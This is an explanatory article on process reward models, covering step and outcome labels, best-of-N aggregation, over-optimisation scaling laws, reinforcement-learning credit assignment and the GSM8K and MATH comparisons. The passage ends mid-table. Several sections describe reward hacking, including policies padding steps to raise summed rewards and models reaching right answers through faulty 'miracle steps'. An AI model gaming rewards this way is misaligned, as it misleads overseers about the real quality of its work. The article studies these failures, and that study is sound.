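# Process reward models: using step scores to select solutions and train reasoning models, and how the scores fail

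## Step scores, outcome scores and best-of-N selection

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution to a problem. The solutions usually come from a language model, called the policy or the generator, which works through the problem line by line before stating an answer. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score. Researchers use both kinds of model to pick one solution from many samples, to guide a search over unfinished solutions, and to supply rewards when they train the policy by reinforcement learning.

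Most of the experiments are in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer against the known one with very little computation. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and used it to test an early ORM. MATH is a harder set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, though many papers report results on only 500 of them. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest of 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Scores on GSM8K and MATH from 2021 to 2024 are useful for comparing the methods of those years, but they don't show what current models can do.

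### Steps, labels and training losses

The boundaries between steps are a convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained their generator to put each step on its own line. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes other teams that scored every token (a word or piece of a word), merged neighbouring lines, or used the model's confidence to choose where to split the text. The choice affects any rule that multiplies or adds up step scores, because the same argument can get a different total when it takes six lines instead of three.

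To train an ORM, researchers sample many solutions from the policy and check their final answers. Each solution gets a label y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ORM outputs a score r between 0 and 1, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all solutions:

L(ORM) = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A correct solution scored 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, while a wrong solution with the same score adds 2.303, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to make this prediction after every token, with the same target for every token in a solution, and used the prediction at the last token as the solution's score.

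A PRM needs a label yᵢ for each step i. Its score rᵢ depends on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, and the loss is the same expression summed over the steps:

L(PRM) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their PRM predicts the label right after the last token of each step, so one pass over a solution yields all its scores. The annotators stopped at the first wrong step, partly to keep the comparison with the ORM simple. Step labels and answer labels carry the same information about a correct solution, but when a solution is wrong, only the step labels show where the mistake is.

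Answer labels also give a 1 to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) therefore reported final-answer error separately from trace error, which measures mistakes in the reasoning. Its rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check exists and step feedback elsewhere. A mathematics benchmark has a reliable check of the answer, but that check is complete only if the reasoning doesn't matter.

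### What a step score estimates

Two PRMs with the same architecture and loss can measure different things, because "good step" has two meanings. It can refer to step correctness, which is whether the step is valid given what precedes it, or to a success estimate, which is how likely the policy is to reach the right answer if it continues from that step.

A step's correctness score and its success estimate can differ widely. Suppose the problem is to find x², given that 2x + 6 = 0, and a solution contains the line "so x = 3". That line has a sign error, since x is −3, but the next line squares the number and gets the correct answer, 9. The faulty line should have a correctness score close to 0 and a success estimate close to 1. The opposite case is at least as common in hard problems. A policy makes a valid substitution but gets an expression it cannot simplify, so the step is correct but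 has a low success estimate because the policy almost never finishes from there.

A success estimate also depends on the step and the policy that completes the solution. If a stronger model takes over after the same step, the chance of success goes up, but whether the step is correct doesn't change.

Whether a PRM learns to judge a step's validity or to estimate the chance of success from that step depends mostly on its labels. Human annotators, like those of Lightman and colleagues, judge validity. Monte Carlo labels are success estimates and need no annotators. They are made by completing the solution several times from a given step and counting the correct answers. Liu and colleagues note that a few later models have two output heads and predict both quantities. Papers tend to call either number a "process reward", which makes the distinction easy to miss, but a PRM that is good at one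 task can be poor at the other. For example, the ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, and a success estimate is unsuited to that.

### From step scores to a chosen answer

Majority voting is the simplest way to use many samples and needs no reward model. It draws N solutions from the policy and returns the most common final answer. This works well when the policy's errors are spread over many different answers. It fails when the policy produces one wrong answer more often than the right one, and drawing more samples then makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

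Best-of-N draws the same N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model. It can rescue a right answer that turned up once in a hundred samples, provided that the reward model ranks it first. An ORM supplies the necessary score directly. With a PRM there has to be an aggregation rule that turns a list of step scores into one number, and three rules are in common use:

- The product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes.
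- The minimum, which judges a solution by its weakest step.
- The last score. This makes most sense for success estimates, since the estimate at the final step already takes in everything before it, and comes close to what an ORM predicts.

Multiplying success estimates has no comparable justification. If a three-step solution to a hard problem has an estimated 0.5 chance of reaching the right answer at every step, the product is 0.125, even though the estimated chance stays at 0.5 throughout. The product isn't the probability of any event, though it can still be useful for ranking solutions.

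The three rules can give different results even on a small example. Suppose a policy writes three solutions to one problem, and a PRM scores them as follows.

| Solution | Step scores | Final answer | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 12 | 0.656 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99, 0.80, 0.90 | 15 | 0.713 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60, 0.80, 0.97 | 12 | 0.466 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

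Best-of-N selects B and returns 15 when it uses the product. It selects A when it uses the minimum and C when it uses the last score, and both return 12. Whether C's first score of 0.60 should count against it depends on what the scores mean. If the score is the probability that the step is correct, there is a 40% chance of a mistake in the first line, which nothing later can repair. If it is the probability that the solution will succeed, 0.60 only means that success looked uncertain at the start, and the rise to 0.97 means that it came to look much more likely.

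B wins under the product partly because it has three steps and A has four. If A had made the same argument in three steps, each still scored at 0.90, its product would have been 0.729 and it would have beaten B. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against long solutions, but the bias hardly mattered in their test. Choosing among 1,860 samples per problem, their PRM solved 78.2% of the 500 MATH problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. However, other experiments that Liu and colleagues review suggest that the best rule depends on the PRM.

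Weighted best-of-N combines scores with votes by adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total. With products as the scores, the answer 12 gets 0.656 + 0.466 = 1.122, against 0.713 for the answer 15, so 12 wins even though B has the highest single score. The rule reduces to majority voting if every solution has the same score, and to plain best-of-N if one solution's score is far larger than all the others combined. Compared with plain best-of-N, it is less sensitive to a single abnormally high score, but it gives some weight to how often the policy produces each answer.

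None of these rules can score higher than pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is right. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.01, that is 8% for N = 8 and 92% for N = 256. Reaching pass@N would require a perfect selector, so the gap between pass@N and best-of-N accuracy measures how often the reward model picks a wrong sample when a right one is available.

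### Over-optimisation

Drawing more samples tends to raise the highest score in the batch, but it may not raise the quality of the solution with that score. Over-optimisation occurs when selecting more strongly for a score starts to lower the true quality the score is meant to measure.

To say how hard best-of-N selects, researchers usually measure how far it moves the distribution of outputs away from the policy's own. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them. Rank everything the policy could write by its score, and let u be the fraction of the policy's output that scores lower than a given solution. For a single random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹, since the other N − 1 samples all have to fall below it. The average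 of log u under this density is −1/N, and so the divergence comes to

log N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 8 and 4.55 nats for N = 256. Taking 32 times as many samples moves the distribution less than four times as far, so best-of-N is considered a gentle form of optimisation.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence. Papers had quoted it as exact for some years. The derivation above assumes that no two samples tie, but ties are common when a policy has few possible outputs. In their example, the policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most make the better one certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without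 limit as N increases. The bound is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which is often a reasonable assumption for long written solutions. But when a problem has only a couple of plausible answers, the distribution over final answers can move much less than the distribution over solution texts.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on what happens along this axis. Collecting enough human judgements to compare a reward model's score with true quality would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those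 labels. They then optimised a policy's responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves for best-of-N fitted the form

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines after that. To get a feeling for the shape, take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.35. The true reward is then 0.68 at N = 8, reaches its maximum of 0.71 at about N = 20, and is down to 0.54 at N = 256. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on a run with N up to 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and more than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

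For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d), with different coefficients. It produced far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so the same divergence in nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Why does the true reward fall, and not just level off? If the proxy were the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting harder would still raise the truth on average, only by less than the proxy promised. The decline means that the errors have a worse structure than that. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an account for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right solution beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples the averages of the two groups decide this contest,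 and with many samples the upper tails do. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, that right solutions have the higher mean, and that wrong ones have the larger spread. Accuracy then rises and later falls, and the best wrong solution catches up at roughly

N* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.3, it is about 259. So a modest change in how erratically a reward model scores wrong solutions can decide whether 256 samples are a help or a hazard.

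Yano and colleagues checked the assumptions on 2,878 problem-generator pairs from MATH, GSM8K and two other benchmarks, using 10,000 responses per pair and six reward models. Correct responses had higher mean scores, and incorrect ones often had larger score variance. In some settings, accuracy fell as N grew, even though pass@N rose. These reward models scored whole responses, so the result applies to PRMs only by analogy, though the mechanism doesn't depend on where a score comes from. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways performance can change as N grows: steady improvement, immediate decline, a fall followed by a rise, and the familiar rise followed by a fall.

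Training a reward model on more comparisons increases the gain from selection, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. In their theory, the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further selection adds nothing to the attainable gain and may do harm. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but log M fit nearly as well (0.990), so that experiment alone doesn't establish which relationship is correct. In the theory, each tenfold increase in comparisons extends the useful range of selection by about 2.3 nats, and each extension adds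 less to the attainable gain than the one before.

### Rewards at the end of a solution and after each step

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning makes tokens that led to high reward more likely and tokens that led to low reward less likely. The policy writes a solution token by token, and each token is an action. With an ORM, or a simple answer check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the whole reward arrives at the last token, whereas a PRM gives a reward at the end of each step. Many training runs also subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original policy, to keep the policy from drifting too far.

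The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which of several hundred tokens made the solution right or wrong. A single 0 at the end of a long solution gives very little information about where the error is. Lightman and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training an outcome reward model (ORM). On hard problems, they note, most solutions contain an error somewhere, so the model learns little from one more negative label.

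Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) tackles this with a second network, the value model, which predicts from any point in the text how much reward is still to come. The difference between what follows and what the value model expected is the advantage A of a token. PPO then compares the new policy's probability for each token with the old policy's. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the quantity to maximise is

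min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ within a narrow band around 1. Once a token with a positive advantage has become, say, 20% more likely, there is nothing further to gain from it in that round. This keeps single updates small. The value model deserves a second look, because with a 0-or-1 reward at the end and no penalty term it predicts the policy's chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. That is a success estimate. PPO with an answer check thus trains something very like a PRM as a by-product, at the cost of keeping another large network in memory.

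Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If one solution out of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the right solution and −0.58 for each of the others. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so if a wrong solution has nine sound steps and one mistake, GRPO penalises every token equally, including those in the sound steps. If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the group's rewards do not change the policy.

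GRPO can use step scores to treat the steps of a solution differently. Each step score is normalised against all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose a solution has scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.15, with the mistake in the third step, and the group has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The normalised scores are 1.17, 1.00, −1.67 and −1.50, so the advantages of the four steps are −1.00, −2.17, −3.17 and −1.50. Training therefore discourages the faulty third step most and the correct first step least.

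Summing the step scores also allows reward hacking, in which a policy learns to collect reward without doing the task. Every additional step with an above-average score raises the total, whether or not the solution needs it.

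## Step labels against answer labels: the 2022 and 2023 comparisons on GSM8K and MATH

Step labels from human annotators cost far more than answer labels, so they are worth collecting only if they lead to a better reward model or better reasoning. Two teams tested this with human judgements of step correctness. In 2022 a DeepMind team found PRMs and ORMs almost equally good at picking right answers to GSM8K problems, but in 2023 an OpenAI team found a PRM clearly better than an ORM on MATH.

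### The DeepMind experiment on GSM8K

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, compared two ways of training a policy from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The first fine-tuned the model to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, which supply hundreds of tokens of supervision per problem. The second gave the model five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. This method used one to four tokens of supervision per problem, the length of the final answer.

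The team measured final-answer error, the share of the 1,319 test problems that a system answers incorrectly, and trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Trace error excludes solutions with wrong answers because a simple check of the answer catches those, but that check misses bad reasoning that ends in the right number. For example, a policy trained on final answers was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. It calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12, which is correct. To measure trace error, annotators checked 200 correct-answer solutions per system.

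Both reward models make a prediction after every step. The ORM's target at each step was whether the final answer was right. The team trained it on 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, about 680,000 in all. For the PRM, annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that a solver would have to undo to reach the answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. The annotators saw three solutions per problem, and only for problems on which the policy's majority answer was wrong. After the team threw out unreliable annotators' work and some ambiguous problems, 1,560 solutions to 530 problems remained, with 9,856 step labels. Because this was so little data, the team started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights.

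At test time, each system sampled 96 solutions per problem. Systems without a reward model took a majority vote. The others used weighted best-of-N to choose an answer, then returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

The team also trained some policies with expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning that alternates between search and imitation. The policy generates many solutions, a filter selects the good ones, and the policy is fine-tuned on them. The team tried three filters. The first kept solutions with the correct final answer. The second kept the solution that the ORM scored highest out of 96. The third used the PRM to select one step at a time: the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the candidate with the highest PRM score was kept, and the policy continued from it, for up to 15 steps. The team ran five rounds and kept the policy with the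 lowest test-set error, which biases the results slightly in favor of these systems.

| Policy training | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples, then expert iteration with ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
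| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then expert iteration with ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then expert iteration with PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

On GSM8K, the step annotations added almost nothing to what the ORM could already do. For the imitation policy, switching from the ORM to the PRM lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%, or about nine problems out of 1,319, and trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two solutions in 200. The two reward models also performed similarly with expert iteration.

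The large differences in trace error are between policies. Policies trained only on final answers had a trace error of at least 12.4%, even when an ORM chose among their solutions, although their final-answer error was close to that of the imitation policies. A policy that first imitated worked solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% with ORM selection. Uesato and colleagues give 12.4% as the best trace error of any model trained directly on final-answer correctness, but given the 3.7% result, it is better read as the best for policies that never had worked solutions to imitate.

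These trace errors are noisy. Two annotators checking the same right-answer solution agreed on whether it was sound 87% of the time, but since most solutions are sound, much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 at perfect agreement, was only 0.34. If a solution counts as faulty only when both annotators object, the 12.4% trace error falls to 2.1%, and if one objection is enough, it rises to 22.8%. The same two rules give 0.6% and 8.3% for the 4.4% trace error. Because these ranges overlap, the pattern across several pairs of systems is more reliable than any single figure.

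Oddly, the ORM's predictions matched the step labels more often than the answer labels it was trained on. On 913 annotated steps set aside for validation, the agreement was 85% with the step labels and 77% with the answer labels. Part of this gap comes from how the labels are assigned. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step 4, its step labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and its answer labels are all 0. A model cannot predict the mistake from the three sound steps before it, so an ORM will tend to score those steps highly, in agreement with the step labels.

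That can't be the full explanation, because the same order held on the last step alone, where the two labels differ only if a solution has reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps is easier for an ORM than solving the problem internally and comparing answers. This would also explain why expert iteration with the ORM reduced trace error to 5.5% without step labels. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

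### PRM800K and the choice of what to label

Lightman and colleagues asked a narrower question. They kept the policy fixed and compared only the reward models, using best-of-N. They fine-tuned the generator on some of its own right-answer solutions, but only so that it would write one step per line, and they trained no policy on the reward models' scores. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point. It opens with a model trained to a new state of the art "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds like reinforcement learning on step rewards, but the results that follow come from reward models choosing among finished solutions. The experiment is therefore evidence about selection and doesn't test whether step rewards make a better policy. The DeepMind runs had tested that and found no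 difference between PRM and ORM.

The team built its large reward models from GPT-4 before it had any training on human preferences, and first trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. The team released the step labels as PRM800K, a public dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, it moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set, leaving 500 for testing. Annotators first labelled 30 screening questions and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer.

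The label "neutral" was for steps that were valid but made no progress, or were subtly misleading. This let the team decide later whether to count such steps as right or wrong. The choice changed accuracy on the 500 problems by less than a percentage point.

Stopping at the first error kept labelling costs down, and it also justifies the product rule. Annotators had accepted every step before a labelled one, so the PRM learns how likely a step is to be right given that all earlier steps are right, which is what the product rule assumes each score measures. The DeepMind labels instead marked whether all the steps so far were correct, so the prediction after the last step already covered the entire solution.

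Labelling a random wrong solution often wastes an annotator's time, because the PRM already detects the mistake. The team therefore showed annotators "convincing" wrong answers, which are solutions that the current PRM scored highly despite a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of them. Most of the data came from ten rounds of labelling, and the team used a retrained PRM to select the solutions for each new round. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer. However, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because annotators also labelled the good steps before the mistake.

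A later team found that PRM800K's labels transferred poorly to a different policy, but Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, trained a PRM on the dataset that located errors better than the open-source PRMs they tested.

### Results on MATH and on unseen exams

With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer on 78.2% of the 500 problems, the ORM on 72.4% and majority voting on 69.6%. The PRM therefore beat the ORM by 29 problems. It was ahead at every number of solutions tested, and its lead widened as that number grew. Weighting the votes by PRM scores made no noticeable difference, whereas it had improved the DeepMind team's results by about a percentage point.

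Lightman and colleagues also split the problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N grew, a mild case of over-optimisation, while the PRM's accuracy held steady on the same solutions. Choosing the best of 1,860 samples corresponds to a divergence of at most 6.53 nats by the best-of-N formula, so the PRM's accuracy held up under fairly strong selection. Extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth, where the generator may need hundreds of attempts to produce one good solution. The generator solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, but the PRM still ranked a valid solution first.

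GPT-4's pretraining data probably included some MATH problems, since people discuss them online. The team therefore added questions from exams released after that data was compiled: Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, and the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
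|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC problems, the closest to MATH. So an ORM trained on competition problems could be worse than no reward model when the subject changed. The PRM beat both alternatives on every exam. It led the ORM by only about four points on the AMC problems but by almost 18 on calculus, which suggests that its advantage is larger on unfamiliar questions. The calculus gap, however, amounts to just eight of 45 questions. How far these results extended beyond science and mathematics was unknown at the time. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain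 Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later compared verifiers across 14 domains.

### The same solutions with three sets of labels

The results above compare the best PRM with the best ORM that the team could build, and the two models differed in more than the type of label. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a dataset more than ten times the size of PRM800K that shared no solutions with it. The PRM learned from fewer solutions, which were selected because they were deceptive and were mostly wrong. Training the ORM only on the PRM800K solutions would have put it at a disadvantage, since it would have seen very few right answers. The team also tried training the ORM on PRM800K mixed with random solutions, but this didn't improve it.

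The comparison was also complicated because an ORM could be worse for either of two reasons. It gets only one label per solution, and the answer check gives positive labels to correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

Paying people to label matched datasets would have cost too much. The team used the large PRM as the annotator instead, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used a gold reward model, and trained small models whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less compute than GPT-4's. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and gave identical solutions three different sets of labels:

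- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step that it rejected;
- one label per solution from the large PRM, positive only if it accepted every step;
- one label per solution from the answer check.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" treated a step as wrong whenever the large PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%, because that model rated steps somewhat too favorably.

When choosing among 500 solutions, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct one most often at every dataset size. Among the best models from each series, the one trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than the one trained on labels from the answer check. The difference between those two shows the harm from counting solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The remaining difference, between step labels and whole-solution labels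 from the same PRM, shows the value of knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline, because MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, but they leave the choice to the reader.

I think the large-scale result lacked this sort of evidence, but the comparison matches the number of solutions, not the cost of labeling them. A person has to read a solution to label its steps, while checking an answer is free, so a team with a fixed budget would be comparing a small set of step labels with a very large set of answer labels.

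The team used the same set-up to estimate how much it helped to select convincing wrong answers for labelling. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong. From the slopes of the accuracy curves, they estimated that this was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. Retraining the selecting model between rounds gave no further benefit and was unstable for reasons the team couldn't diagnose, even though they had relied on such retraining to collect PRM800K.

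### Why the verdicts differed

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale curves, a little step supervision gives similar accuracy to a lot of answer supervision. The DeepMind team had made roughly this comparison, with step labels on 1,560 solutions and answer labels on about 680,000. PRM800K has 48 times as many labelled solutions as DeepMind's step-labelled dataset and 81 times as many step labels. The DeepMind PRM had also started from the ORM's weights and then trained at a very low learning rate, so the two models were unlikely to rank solutions very differently.

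The evidence for task difficulty as an alternative explanation is weaker than the dataset names suggest. Majority voting failed on 22.3% of GSM8K problems for the DeepMind imitation policy and on 30.4% of the MATH problems for OpenAI's generator, so the two tests were not so far apart in difficulty for the policies of the day. Within MATH, the PRM led on the easiest fifth of problems as well as the hardest. When Uesato and colleagues tested their GSM8K reward models on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, the PRM had a final-answer error of 67.7% and the ORM 65.4%. Harder problems alone did not give step labels an advantage, although neither model had trained on problems of that kind.

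The small models in the OpenAI experiment also benefited from step labels, so the main cause can't be that only a reward model with a very capable base model can use them. However, a PRM built on GPT-4 produced those labels, so the small models still relied on a strong model as the annotator. The experiment didn't test how they would do with a modest number of human labels.

The remaining possible explanation is that some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which should hurt an ORM more where such solutions are more common. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions from twelve open models and found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K and 18.8% of those on MATH. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. The gap between GSM8K and MATH fits the different results of the two experiments well. But these solutions came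 from 2024 models, and the DeepMind imitation policy had a trace error of 11.4% on GSM8K under majority voting. The ORM's labels in 2022 were therefore probably noisier than the 3.5% implies, and the difference in label noise between the two experiments was probably smaller. The small-scale experiment also limits how much label noise can explain, because step labels kept their lead even when whole solutions were labeled by the large PRM instead of by checking the answer.

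The amount of step supervision is therefore the best-supported explanation, with misleading answer labels as a contributing cause. Neither team repeated the GSM8K comparison with tens of thousands of annotated solutions and a PRM that doesn't start from an ORM, which would settle the question.

A deeper disagreement is about why step labels help at all. Lightman and colleagues credit easier credit assignment, since step labels show where a solution went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the information needed for this is less scarce in answer labels than it seems. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each solution and fits step rewards that add up to it. For any new policy, the error in its estimated value is then at most a constant times

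H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of scored solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step, in any situation, more often than the policy that produced the data. The important part is that C compares single steps. A comparison of whole solutions could give a number exponentially larger, and that was the usual reason for thinking that learning from outcomes must be much harder.

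Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap probably comes from the training algorithms, not the labels. I don't think this refutes the OpenAI result. To keep the bound constant, the number of solutions has to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so going from five steps to ten requires eight times as many solutions. That difference is "polynomial", but it is large enough to matter to someone paying for data. The theorem also covers only the reward that the learner observes. If that reward is an answer check, the guarantee covers right answers but doesn't limit trace error.

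### Trace error since 2022

The OpenAI team graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so its 78.2% includes any right answers with faulty reasoning. This grading may even have lowered the PRM's score, because the PRM loses a point whenever it selects a careful solution that ends in a slip over a flawed one that reaches the right answer by luck. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions that reward models had selected. As N grew, accuracy generally rose under both automatic and human grading, but the gap between the two did not close. Human grading lowered pass@N the most, which noticeably narrowed the gap between pass@N and best-of-N. This means that some of the samples with right answers that a reward model seems to miss have faulty reasoning.

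Newer models trained with an answer check still reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, the problem the DeepMind team had measured. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and sorted these flawed solutions into six types. One type, the "miracle step", is a sudden jump to the correct expression after a derivation that doesn't lead there. To find out where such jumps come from, the researchers had the model state an answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. The model may well have remembered some of these answers from pretraining, in which case an answer check rewards it for recalling them.

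They also collected 32 questions that the small model had sometimes answered correctly but never with sound reasoning. On these, four models from 2025 also reached some right answers through faulty reasoning: 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems because the questions were selected for being prone to this failure.

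Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a reward model that gives the whole argument a single score, using a rubric specific to the problem. With the answer check, at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning on 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. The rubric raised that share to 62.6% and made miracle steps 71% less frequent.

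## Math-Shepherd: step labels without human annotators

Few teams could afford to collect human labels on the scale of PRM800K for every new policy or subject. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used Monte Carlo labels instead, with a language model called the completer finishing the partial solutions. These labels are estimates of success, and the paper explicitly defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer.

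### Hard and soft labels

If K of N completions from a step reach the known answer, the soft label is K/N. The hard label is 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

Take the problem of counting the positive divisors of 360. The answer is 24, because 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, and adding one to each exponent and multiplying gives 4 × 3 × 2. Suppose that three solutions begin differently and a completer finishes each of them eight times, with these invented results:

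| Opening step | Valid? | Answers of the eight completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5" | Yes | 24, 24, 6, 24, 24, 18, 24, 24 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "Multiply the exponents 3, 2 and 1" | No | 6, 6, 6, 24, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.125 | 1 |
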